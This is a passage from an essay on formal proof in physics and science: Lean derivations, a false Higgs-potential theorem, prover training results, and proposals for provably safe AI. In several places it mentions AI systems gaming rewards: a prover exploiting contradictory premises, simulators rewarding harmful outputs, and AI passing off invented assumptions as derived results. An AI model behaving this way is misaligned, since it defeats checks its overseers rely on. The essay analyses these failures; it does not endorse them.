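The calculation above supplies the proof that replaces `sorry`. Chemists don't usually write down the conditions `hk` and `hS`, but the theorem is false without them. If $k_d$ were 0, molecules on the surface could never leave. With no gas present, the coverage could then have any value, but the formula gives 0. If $S$ were 0, the equality of the rates would make $A$ 0 too, so the surface would have no sites.

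Written derivations can also contain simple mistakes. In the first manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues submitted, one line of the ordinary derivation used the symbol for empty sites instead of the one for all sites. Lean would have rejected the line, but neither they nor the reviewers noticed the mistake. Someone who read the paper online found it.

A more complicated model, BET, lets molecules pile up in layers. Layer $i$ covers an area proportional to $Cx^i$, where $C$ is a constant and $x$ grows with the pressure. Adding up infinitely many layers gives the amount of gas per unit of area:

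$$\frac{C\sum_{i\ge1} i\,x^i}{1+C\sum_{i\ge1} x^i} = \frac{Cx}{(1-x)(1-x+Cx)}$$

Lean accepts this only if $x$ is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the sums don't converge. The 1938 paper that introduced the model also argues that $x$ reaches 1 exactly at the pressure where the gas condenses. Bobbin and colleagues had trouble reproducing that argument in Lean, so they made its conclusion a premise.

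Lean's default values caused a different problem in the equations of motion. The first attempt described a constant quantity as one whose derivative is 0. But Lean sets the derivative to 0 wherever it doesn't exist, so a car whose speed jumped from 0 to 5 metres per second would have zero acceleration throughout. The proofs therefore needed an added assumption that the motion is smooth.

### A false theorem about the Higgs field

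These derivations were already well understood. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, applied the same method to a widely cited research paper and found that its main theorem on stability was false.

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, whose value at each point is a pair of complex numbers called a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second field of the same kind. The model's potential gives the energy for each combination of the two fields' values. The potential is stable if it never falls below some fixed number $c$. Otherwise the energy could fall without limit.

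In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel rewrote the potential so that stability means

$$c \le K_0\,J_2(k) + K_0^2\,J_4(k)$$

for every $K_0 > 0$ and every vector $k$ of length at most 1. Here $K_0$ measures the combined size of the two doublets, and $k$ describes how they relate to each other. The functions $J_2$ and $J_4$ depend on the model's parameters. This step is correct. The 2006 paper then claims that the potential is stable exactly when every $k$ satisfies

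$$J_4(k) > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \big(J_4(k) = 0 \text{ and } J_2(k) \ge 0\big)$$

The condition guarantees that the energy has a lower limit for each $k$. For instance, if $J_4$ is positive and $J_2$ is negative, the lowest energy is $-J_2^2/(4J_4)$. But stability requires a single lower limit for all $k$, and the lowest energies may fall without limit as $k$ changes.

Tooby-Smith found a potential for which they do, with $J_2 = k_2$ and $J_4 = (1-k_1)^2$. $J_4$ is 0 only where $k_1 = 1$. Since $k$ has length at most 1, $k_2$ must then be 0, so the condition from 2006 holds. Yet the lowest energy is −1 at $k = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$, −2.25 at $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and −12.25 at $(0.96, -0.28, 0)$. It falls without limit as $k_1$ approaches 1, so the potential is unstable.

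The correct condition, which Tooby-Smith proved in Lean, requires $J_4$ to be non-negative everywhere and a single number $c$ to satisfy $J_2^2 \le 4cJ_4$ wherever $J_2$ is negative.

The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable ones. Many physicists test stability using only the part of the potential that $J_4$ describes, and the error doesn't invalidate those results. Tooby-Smith therefore expects little effect on later work.

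As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalisation has revealed in a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise. One paper can't show how common such errors are, but he picked this one because he expected it to be easy and correct. He made no extensive use of AI, so the result is evidence for formalisation itself.

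Formalisation played a smaller part in correcting the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result about how reliably an experimenter can distinguish many copies of a quantum state from a set of alternatives. Researchers had already found a gap in the original proof. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, the Lean version confirmed a corrected proof and revealed some minor imprecisions.

### Postulates for a result that nobody can prove

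Many important results in physics have no rigorous proof to formalise. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric theory related to those that describe nuclear forces. Physicists trust their solution because independent calculations agree with it. But a proof would require a rigorous construction of the theory, which nobody has produced.

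Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, therefore formalised the argument as a derivation from eight physical postulates (H0 to H7). One is that the low-energy description breaks down only where a charged particle becomes massless. Another is that physicists can choose which charges to call electric and which magnetic. From these postulates, Douglas proves that in the simplest version of the theory, SU(2), Seiberg and Witten's formula for the interaction strength is the only possible one, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric.

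In Lean, the physical postulates are hypotheses of the theorems, like `rule` in the proof that a whale is a fish, so each theorem's statement shows which postulates it needs. Five classical theorems that the argument needs are not yet in Mathlib, so Douglas declares them as axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind any result. For the uniqueness theorem, it lists Lean's three standard axioms and two of the five classical theorems.

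A short list of assumptions is useful only if each one says what its author intended, and several of Douglas's early versions said almost nothing. H6 describes the theory where the interaction is weak. In the SU(2) case, it says that a function $F$ of a coordinate $a$ has the form

$$F(a) = F_0(a) + c_1(a)\,\Lambda^4 + c_2(a)\,\Lambda^8 + \dots$$

where $F_0$ is a known function and $\Lambda$ is an energy scale. An early version required only that some coefficients $c_1, c_2, \dots$ exist. But every function $F$ passes that test, because one can set $c_1 = (F-F_0)/\Lambda^4$ and make all the other coefficients 0. Douglas added a condition on how the coefficients scale. If $a$ doubles, for example, $c_1$ must fall to a quarter of its value.

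The new version, as printed in the paper's appendix, seems too strong because it also requires each coefficient to be differentiable at every $a$, including 0. A function that scales like $1/a^2$ blows up at 0 unless it is 0 everywhere, so the postulate, read literally, rules out the corrections it should describe. This doesn't affect the SU(2) uniqueness theorem, which states its weak-interaction condition differently. But Lean compiled both this version and the earlier one, which was too weak.

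Trying to prove that a postulate can hold exposed another mistake. Douglas had required a certain symmetry to have order exactly 4 in the SU(2) case, meaning it takes four applications to get back to the start. The symmetry only changes the sign of the relevant coordinate, so two applications are enough.

Douglas also ran 278 checks comparing the formulas with the output of separate numerical software. These checks can catch a wrong sign but not every logical gap. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 numerical checks before a language model reviewed the statements and found three gaps.

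He wrote the formalisation with heavy use of Claude, and he proposes the method as a standard for checking AI-generated physics. He thinks AI systems typically go wrong by inventing an assumption and presenting it as a derived result. Lean would reject such a derivation until the assumption was stated explicitly, and a physicist would then have a definite statement to judge. The history of H6 suggests that judging such a statement can take several attempts.

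### A shared library and its critics

Tooby-Smith started Physlib, which is meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. Its material ranges from electromagnetism to string theory. Contributors can start from a model or an equation, prove what follows, and leave it to others to derive the starting point from something more fundamental.

Krippendorf and colleagues argued in October 2026 that AI-assisted physics needs a library of this kind, with definitions that people have reviewed. AI systems are now good at proving a given statement but weaker at choosing definitions and organising a library, and they write code much faster than anyone can read it. One fault Krippendorf and colleagues describe is a theorem with an impressive name and an empty proof. For example, someone could include conservation of energy in the definition of a physical system and then "prove" that every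 such system conserves energy.

Besides review, Krippendorf and colleagues suggest testing a definition by deriving familiar facts from it, as Bobbin and colleagues did when they proved that the Langmuir formula gives zero coverage at zero pressure. AI can easily produce many such tests. Krippendorf and colleagues also recommend stating physical assumptions as hypotheses, as Douglas does. If two incompatible assumptions were declared as axioms, Lean could prove any statement in every file that imports them.

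Reviewers' time is the main constraint. Physlib, unlike Mathlib, has no organisation that pays people to review contributions. It keeps work that has had a lighter review in a separate section, PhyslibAlpha. Two of the paper's three authors disclose a stake in the matter. Tooby-Smith helps maintain Physlib, and Leopoldo Sarra works for Axiomatic AI, a company that develops formalisation tools. The paper's point about definitions is still convincing, because Douglas's faulty ones compiled in Lean.

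Review can establish that a definition matches the one in the literature, but that definition may itself be wrong. In *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University raises this objection to an earlier project by Douglas and three colleagues. They proved in Lean that the simplest quantum field, one whose particles never interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms.

Woit replies that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, so nobody can claim to have formalised the subject. The project defines a field theory as a probability distribution over possible fields. He says this definition doesn't fit the theories that describe real particles and forces, and that work on it has stalled after fifty years. Nobody doubted the proof itself. Woit calls formalising the old definition "an expedition headed down such a blind alley" and thinks the field needs a new one.

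In the comments, the physicist Erhard Seiler agrees that the definition is too restrictive, but says it still allows many theories with matter particles. Yoh Tanimoto defends a related set of axioms as close to the minimum that any realistic theory must satisfy. Arnold Neumaier disputes Woit's claim that the approach can produce only non-interacting theories in four dimensions, but agrees that the Lean code does nothing to make the important ideas clearer to people.

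Woit's objection is strongest against using formal proof to decide what physicists should work on. It matters less for a result such as Tooby-Smith's, where physicists already use the model and want to know whether a theorem about it is true. It also applies to training, because an AI model that practises on a library's theorems uses that library's definitions, whether or not they are the right ones.

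### Training provers on physics

In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well provers trained on mathematics perform on physics. They wrote 200 problems in Lean, 104 from university textbooks and 96 from competitions. For each, one expert wrote the statement and at least two others checked it. They also built PhysLib, a library of units and physical laws that is separate from the Physlib that Tooby-Smith started. In their library, lengths and times have different types, so Lean rejects adding a length to a time.

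Each model had 16 attempts at every problem, with and without the library:

| Model | Solved without the library | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.0% | 13.0% |

These models are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to what is possible today. The difference between the columns is more informative. The general models gained far more from the library than the specialised provers did, presumably because they are better at using unfamiliar definitions.

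The problems also leave out much of what makes physics hard, because the formal statements already supply the physical laws. Li and colleagues had a language model solve the original question, extracted the laws from its solution, and put those laws into the formal statement. One problem gives a position as $3t^2 - 2t$ and also states that it equals $\tfrac12 at^2 + v_0t$. The prover only has to do the algebra to show that the acceleration $a$ is 6 and the starting speed $v_0$ is −2, in the right units.

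Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysProver*, trained a prover on physics. They took 2,933 training lemmas from PhysLean, as Physlib was then called, and kept 250 others for testing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote ten new conjectures for each training lemma. Of these 29,330 conjectures, 6,971 compiled, and existing provers proved 2,608. Together, the lemmas and the proved conjectures made 5,541 training problems.

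They then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with seven billion parameters, using GRPO with Lean's verdict as the reward. Any proof that contained `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?` earned nothing, which blocks the skipped step that an earlier Lean checker had let through. Training took about eight hours on eight processors. The table gives the number of problems solved within 16 attempts:

| Test | Problems | Before | After |
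|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lemmas | 250 | 85 | 91 |
| MiniF2F, all problems | 244 | 167 | 170 |
| MiniF2F, algebra and number theory from the MATH collection | 130 | 114 | 118 |
| MiniF2F, AIME problems | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| MiniF2F, International Mathematical Olympiad problems | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise on MiniF2F as a sign that physics training also helps with mathematics. Three extra problems out of 244 are weak evidence for that, and chance could easily account for both this gain and the loss of one problem on AIME. The physics gain is also small, at six problems. The test lemmas came from the same library as the training ones, so the model may partly have learned the library's conventions. In one example, the original prover cited lemmas that don't exist, while the trained one correctly used the lemmas in its prompt.

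Whether the model improved depended on how it was trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate the proofs in the data set, many of them written by people, its score on the physics lemmas fell from 34.0% to 27.6%. Training it to imitate its own accepted proofs raised the score to 35.6%, and training it with a reward from Lean raised it to 36.4%. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern with verified software.

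A shortage of material may explain part of the modest result. Zhang and colleagues cite more than a million formal statements for one mathematics prover, Goedel-Prover, and eight million with proofs for another, DeepSeek-Prover. Those eight million are over 1,400 times as many as they had for physics. They could also use only 3,183 lemmas from PhysLean, about 1% of the number of theorems in Mathlib.

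Translating physics textbooks automatically would produce more machine-checked proofs, but the translations may no longer be about physics. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) built a system that lets a physicist with little Lean experience formalise problems together with AI agents. They used it on 200 university problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, and every resulting proof compiled. However, in most of the quantum mechanics proofs, the code replaces the physical objects with simpler mathematical ones, so Lean verifies a solution to a different problem. The paper calls this notational collapse.

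A substitute can be harmless if it keeps the properties the argument needs. But if a translator represents a particle's position $x$ and momentum $p$ as ordinary numbers, the assumptions contradict each other. Quantum mechanics requires that $xp - px = i\hbar$, where $\hbar$ is a nonzero constant, and for numbers $xp - px$ is always 0. Finite tables of numbers, or matrices, don't work either, because the diagonal entries of $xp - px$ always add up to 0, and those of $i\hbar$ times the identity matrix don't. A prover could exploit the contradiction to earn the full reward, as with the theorem that assumed 4 was prime.

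## What a proof leaves unchecked in an empirical claim

Medical researchers can rarely derive a drug's effect from theory, so they give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. Suppose they report that it lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). A proof assistant can check the mathematical part of that claim, but not what happened in the clinic.

Take a trial with four patients. Without the drug, their blood pressures would be 140, 150, 160 and 170, and the drug lowers each of them by 5. The researchers give it to two patients, whom they can choose in six ways:

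| Patients who get the drug | Their average with it | Average of the other two | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 150 | 140 | 165 | −25 |
| 140 and 160 | 145 | 160 | −15 |
| 140 and 170 | 150 | 155 | −5 |
| 150 and 160 | 150 | 155 | −5 |
| 150 and 170 | 155 | 150 | +5 |
| 160 and 170 | 160 | 145 | +15 |

The six measured effects average −5, which is the true effect. The same holds for any number of patients, even if the drug affects each one differently. Let $y_i(1)$ be patient $i$'s blood pressure with the drug and $y_i(0)$ without it. If every group $T$ of $m$ patients out of $n$ is equally likely to get the drug, then

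$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in T} y_i(1) - \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\notin T} y_i(0)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i(1)-y_i(0)\big)$$

The proof is short. Each patient is in $T$ with probability $m/n$, and the first average divides by $m$, so patient $i$ contributes $y_i(1)/n$ to it on average. The same argument applies to the other average, so the estimate is unbiased. Lean can check the theorem, and a program verifier such as Dafny can check that the analysis code computes the difference between the two averages.

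Random assignment is an assumption of the theorem, as `rule` was in the proof that a whale is a fish, so Lean doesn't check whether it happened. A doctor who quietly gives the drug to the two healthiest patients will measure −25, and the theorem will still be true. Lean also can't determine whether the instruments were accurate, or whether the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. The right-hand side of the equation averages over only the patients in the trial.

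Krippendorf and colleagues make a similar division for physics, where a proof assistant can't settle whether a theorem's assumptions suit the system under study.

### Instruments and simplifications

If every blood pressure cuff reads 3 mmHg too high, the error cancels when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. But if the nurses know who got the drug and round those patients' readings down by 2 mmHg on average, a useless drug will appear to work. Hiding the assignment from the nurses prevents this, but a proof can't check whether it stayed hidden.

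Data often reach a computer only after people have done much of the scientific work. Davis (2017), in *Proof Verification Technology and Physics*, gives the example of BACON, a program from around 1980 that "discovered" Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the sun. BACON started from a table of those periods and distances. Kepler had only the positions of planets and stars in the sky, observed over years from a planet that was itself moving. Instruments also rely on theories of their own, and justifying the equipment can take more advanced physics than the experiment is about.

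Scientists also have to choose what to simplify. Someone modeling a pendulum must decide whether to treat the weight as a single point, whether to let the string stretch and whether to include the earth's rotation. Davis observes that physicists largely agree on how to make such choices, but nobody has turned that skill into rules a program could check. In the drug trial, the usual formula for the uncertainty treats the average readings as following a bell curve. Lean can check a bound on the resulting error only if somebody states how far the real readings may depart from the assumptions behind the formula.

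Formalising an argument can at least expose a hidden assumption. Ellerman (2025), in *Examples of utility to empirical science*, asked Lean users how Lean could help with questions such as those in population genetics. The mathematician Timothy Chow recalled that István Németi and his collaborators, while studying the logical foundations of special relativity, found that the theory needs a separate assumption that the laws of physics are the same at every scale. Without it, ants and elephants could live under slightly different laws. Chow doubted that physicists care about this, and argued that ordinary mathematical rigour already gives science most of the benefits. Tooby-Smith answered that he is a physicist and does care. Formal proofs have since become much easier to produce, which weakens the objection that they take too much effort but doesn't show that scientists were getting many answers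 wrong without them.

### Claims that are only probable

A trial result comes with a margin of error. Suppose each group has 200 patients and their blood pressure changes have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{144/200 + 144/200} = 1.2$ mmHg, and the usual 95% interval around a fall of 5 mmHg runs from 2.6 to 7.4. Lean can check that, under stated assumptions, this method produces an interval containing the true effect in about 95% of trials, but not whether this trial is one of them.

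A logical conclusion still follows when someone adds assumptions, but Davis points out that new information can undermine a statistical one. The interval from 2.6 to 7.4 becomes much less convincing when a reader learns that the researchers measured 20 outcomes and reported only the most favourable, even if every calculation in the paper is correct. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the 20 intervals would exclude zero 64% of the time.

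### When a prediction fails

Suppose a second trial finds no effect. The prediction that it would find one depended on the drug working ($H$) and on further assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_k$, such as that the patients took their pills and that the cuffs were accurate:

$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \rightarrow O$$

If the predicted observation $O$ doesn't occur, at least one statement on the left is false, but logic doesn't determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. When Uranus deviated from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, assumed there was another planet and found Neptune. Some astronomers also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury deviated from its path, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

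A failed experiment is less informative than a rejected proof. Lean reports where a proof first goes wrong, and Kim and Yun used that location in their step rewards. A trial that finds no effect doesn't show which step in the model's reasoning was wrong, so a reward based on the trial would penalize every step, including the correct ones.

Probability can weigh the possible explanations for a failed prediction more sensibly. Suppose the researchers were 80% sure that the drug works, and thought there was a 10% chance that the patients would skip their pills. The trial has a 10% chance of finding no effect if the drug works and the patients take it, and a 95% chance otherwise. If the trial finds no effect, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the drug works from 80% to 44%, and raises the probability that the patients skipped their pills from 10% to 28%. Counting the leftover pills would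 help to separate the two explanations.

Davis states the general version, as something to build on and to argue against. Given the results $D$ of some experiments, choose the theory $H$ that maximises

$$P(D \mid H)\,P(H), \qquad P(H) \propto 2^{-|H|}$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so one that is ten bits longer has to make the results 1,024 times as likely to compensate. Lean could check this arithmetic. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and Davis asks whether any language can describe experiments without already assuming some theory. He also notes that most of the length would go into describing particular situations, such as the shape of a coastline for a theory of tides. In 2017 he expected that formalising college physics in this full sense would be orders of magnitude more work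 than formalising college mathematics.

### Laws that fit both axioms and data

Two systems search for scientific formulas by combining measurements with a formal theory. They show what logic can add to data, although neither trains a language model.

AI-Descartes, which Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) present in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, first looks for short formulas that fit the measurements. A theorem prover then tries to derive each one from axioms. If it can't, the system measures how far the formula's predictions are from those of the theory. For Kepler's third law, the axioms were Newton's account of gravity and circular motion, which imply that

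$$p = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi^2 d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}}$$

where $p$ is the orbital period, $d$ is the distance, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The table shows three of the formulas that the search found. The last two come from data that also cover planets of other stars.

| Formula for $p$ | Largest error on the data | Largest distance from the theory, same points | Largest distance at other values |
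|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3}$ | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3/m_1}$ | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $\sqrt{m_1^2m_2^3/d + 0.1319\,d^3/m_1}$ | 16.4% | 11.0% | over 550 times the true value |

The first formula leaves out mass, which works only because every planet in its data orbits the same sun. For a star twice as heavy, it would overestimate the period by about 41%. The second formula has a fairly large error on the data but stays close to the theory, so if Newton's laws hold, most of that error comes from the measurements. Comparing the third formula with the theory shows that it is badly wrong at values that nobody measured.

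None of the formulas AI-Descartes found for Kepler's law could be derived from the axioms. It did prove one formula for Langmuir's model of gas on a surface. In a test about moving clocks, it didn't recover Einstein's formula, but comparing its candidates with Newtonian and relativistic axioms showed which theory explained the measurements better.

AI-Hilbert uses the theory during the search as well as afterwards. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, write a law as a polynomial equation $q(x) = 0$ and minimise

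$$\sum_i |q(\bar x_i)| + \lambda\, d(q)$$

The sum measures how badly $q$ fits the data points $\bar x_i$, and $d(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to the nearest polynomial that follows from the axioms. Pres and colleagues' target for language models similarly adds a weighted consistency term to a score for single answers, but here the first term comes from measurements. When $d(q)$ is 0, the program also returns a proof. For example, if the axioms are $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0$, the proof is a way of writing $q$ as a multiple of $h_1$ plus a multiple of $h_2$.

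Axioms can replace some of the data needed to find a rule. In a toy problem where the rule was $y = x$, the program needed four data points without axioms, two with them, and one with both axioms and a preference for simple formulas. The problem is very artificial, since none of the data points satisfies the axioms. Finding a law from few, noisy measurements is a harder test. AI-Feynman, a system that uses data without axioms, had recovered all 100 laws in a benchmark from 100,000 exact observations each. Given ten slightly noisy observations, it recovered 40 of the 81 laws that Cornelio and colleagues tried.

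AI-Hilbert can also use data to identify which assumption to drop. Contradictory axioms imply everything, so every formula would be at distance 0 from them. The program therefore limits how many axioms a derivation may use and searches for a subset that also explains the measurements. Cory-Wright and colleagues tested this on real data with two conflicting axioms, and again with a false law added to a correct theory. The program recovered the right law both times. This partly answers Duhem and Quine, but only for assumptions that somebody has written down, and nobody would have listed "the patients took their pills" as an axiom about the drug.

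The laws in these tests were already known. The published version of the AI-Hilbert paper adds that the method handles only polynomials, so it can't directly use most theories with derivatives or integrals. It also reports that the method failed on problems with more than 15 variables when the proofs could be complicated. The user also has to choose $\lambda$. A high value limits how much the data can change the result, which helps when the theory is correct and the data are noisy but hurts when the theory is false and the data are good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats both systems as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need.

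### Experiments as rewards

A more direct way to train on facts is to base the reward on experimental results. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* describes a loop in which AI proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment and evaluates the result before trying again. A reward based on that result checks the claim against observation, which a proof cannot do.

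The easiest experiment is to run a program. Ma and colleagues did this in 2026 when they rewarded a model partly for passing Python projects' own tests. A drug trial is at the other extreme. A training update based on eight attempts, each tested on 400 patients, would need 3,200 people. Lean checks a proof in seconds, but each trial might take 12 weeks. At that rate, a hundred updates in a row would take 23 years, even if all eight trials in each update ran at once.

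Noise can also distort the reward. Suppose all eight drugs are useless and the reward is the measured fall in blood pressure. With a standard error of 1.2 mmHg, the drug with the best result will appear to lower blood pressure by about 1.7 mmHg on average. GRPO would give this drug an advantage of about +1.6, even though the differences are due to chance. Over many groups, these unrelated errors tend to cancel, but few developers could afford that many trials.

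Simulations avoid the delay by replacing the world with a model of it. A simulator that represents the arteries but not the kidneys would reward a model for proposing a drug that lowers blood pressure and destroys the kidneys. Training would favor outputs that exploit such omissions, just as Tan's model found specifications it could satisfy by returning 0. Developers could also reward a model for predicting the results of finished trials. This is fast and uses real data, but the model's training text may already include the results.

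For most of science, I think formal checks will be more useful for deciding which experiments to run than for replacing them. Rejecting a design because its analysis code is wrong takes seconds, but if nobody finds the mistake until after the trial, the trial is wasted.

### A proof that an AI system is safe

The most ambitious proposal for applying proofs to the physical world is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It calls for developers of powerful AI to provide a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Szegedy, the early advocate of training AI on formal mathematics,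 is a co-author.

Suppose an AI system controls a hospital drip of blood-pressure medicine. The specification is that the patient's pressure must never fall below 90 mmHg. The world model assumes that readings are accurate to within 5 mmHg and that each unit of medicine lowers the pressure by between 2 and 8. If the monitor reads 120, the true pressure could be as low as 115, and three units could lower it to 91. A verifier can prove that a limit of three units is safe, and it would reject four, which could lower the pressure to 83.

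This proof covers every patient whose response is in the assumed range, without predicting any patient's exact response. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way, by requiring the system to be safe for a set of possible responses. But a patient outside the assumed range, whose pressure falls by 12 per unit, could drop to 79 on the approved dose. A wider range would protect that patient but mean less medicine for everyone else.

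Small errors in the model also add up. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability of staying safe at no less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step in an argument has an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand steps are all correct is about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, the error rate must be about one in 100,000 per step, and somebody has to establish that rate by observation.

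Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that no adequate world model exists for the most important dangers. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

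Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The model would also need data about the body's initial state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain already takes up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise thinks safety proofs for biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

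Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it useless. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I find this unconvincing, because such a system only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. Their best reply is that any safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write formal models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee.

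Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He wants engineers to design systems that people can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary life. One commenter doubted this, arguing that nobody could work out even the details of how water freezes from quantum theory alone. Another defended Omohundro's claim about physics but thought the doubts about formal verification were probably right.

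Another reply gives an example that involves no physics. A program could be proven to do exactly what its author intended, and its harmless-looking requests could still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Ruling that out would require a model of all the software the program might contact.

Omohundro also relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, but this doesn't weaken Dickson's objection, which concerns the model of the world and not the difficulty of the proof. The objection is weakest where the danger is narrow and the system is artificial. A defender of the proposals notes that they include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proving this requires a list of sequences, not a simulated body. Such a machine could still make a pathogen that isn't on the list.

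### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA had moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools with which any capable model can write and check formal proofs. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and will concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects continue,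 including one on supply chains for medicines. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's argument. That argument is weakest against the new focus, where the proofs are mostly about software. The new focus also has a good precedent in seL4, a formally verified core for an operating system. In an American military programme, seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) has also narrowed its aims. It dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name because its author found the original paper "very scifi" and preferred easier, less controversial work.

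ARIA still hopes to formalise models of climate, epidemics and the economy. For these, Ammann suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". That is realistic, but a consistent model of an epidemic can predict the wrong number of deaths.

### A test on results that nobody knows yet

Researchers could test whether formal checks improve empirical accuracy by using clinical trials that have started but whose results have not been released. Copies of one AI system would estimate each drug's effect from earlier data. One group of copies would have to list its assumptions and prove that its code and statistics follow from them. Another would use the same amount of compute for informal review and ordinary software tests. When the trial results came out, the researchers would compare both sets of estimates with them.

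The difference might be small. Suppose 30% of the estimates turn out to be wrong without formal checks, and mathematical or coding mistakes cause a tenth of those failures. Even a perfect checker would raise the success rate only from 70% to 73%. Each group would need about 1,800 estimates for that gap to be twice its standard error, so the researchers should also record why each estimate failed. If nearly all the failures came from unrepresentative patients or bad measurements, better proofs would prevent few of them.

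A second test would use formal theory as part of the reward. Two copies of a model would train on the same laboratory results, and one would also lose reward for contradicting accepted laws. If that copy predicted new experiments better, or equally well after fewer experiments, AI-Hilbert's advantage would extend to language models and to unknown results. The test should include experiments where the accepted theory fails, since a model that always follows that theory would otherwise look better than it is.
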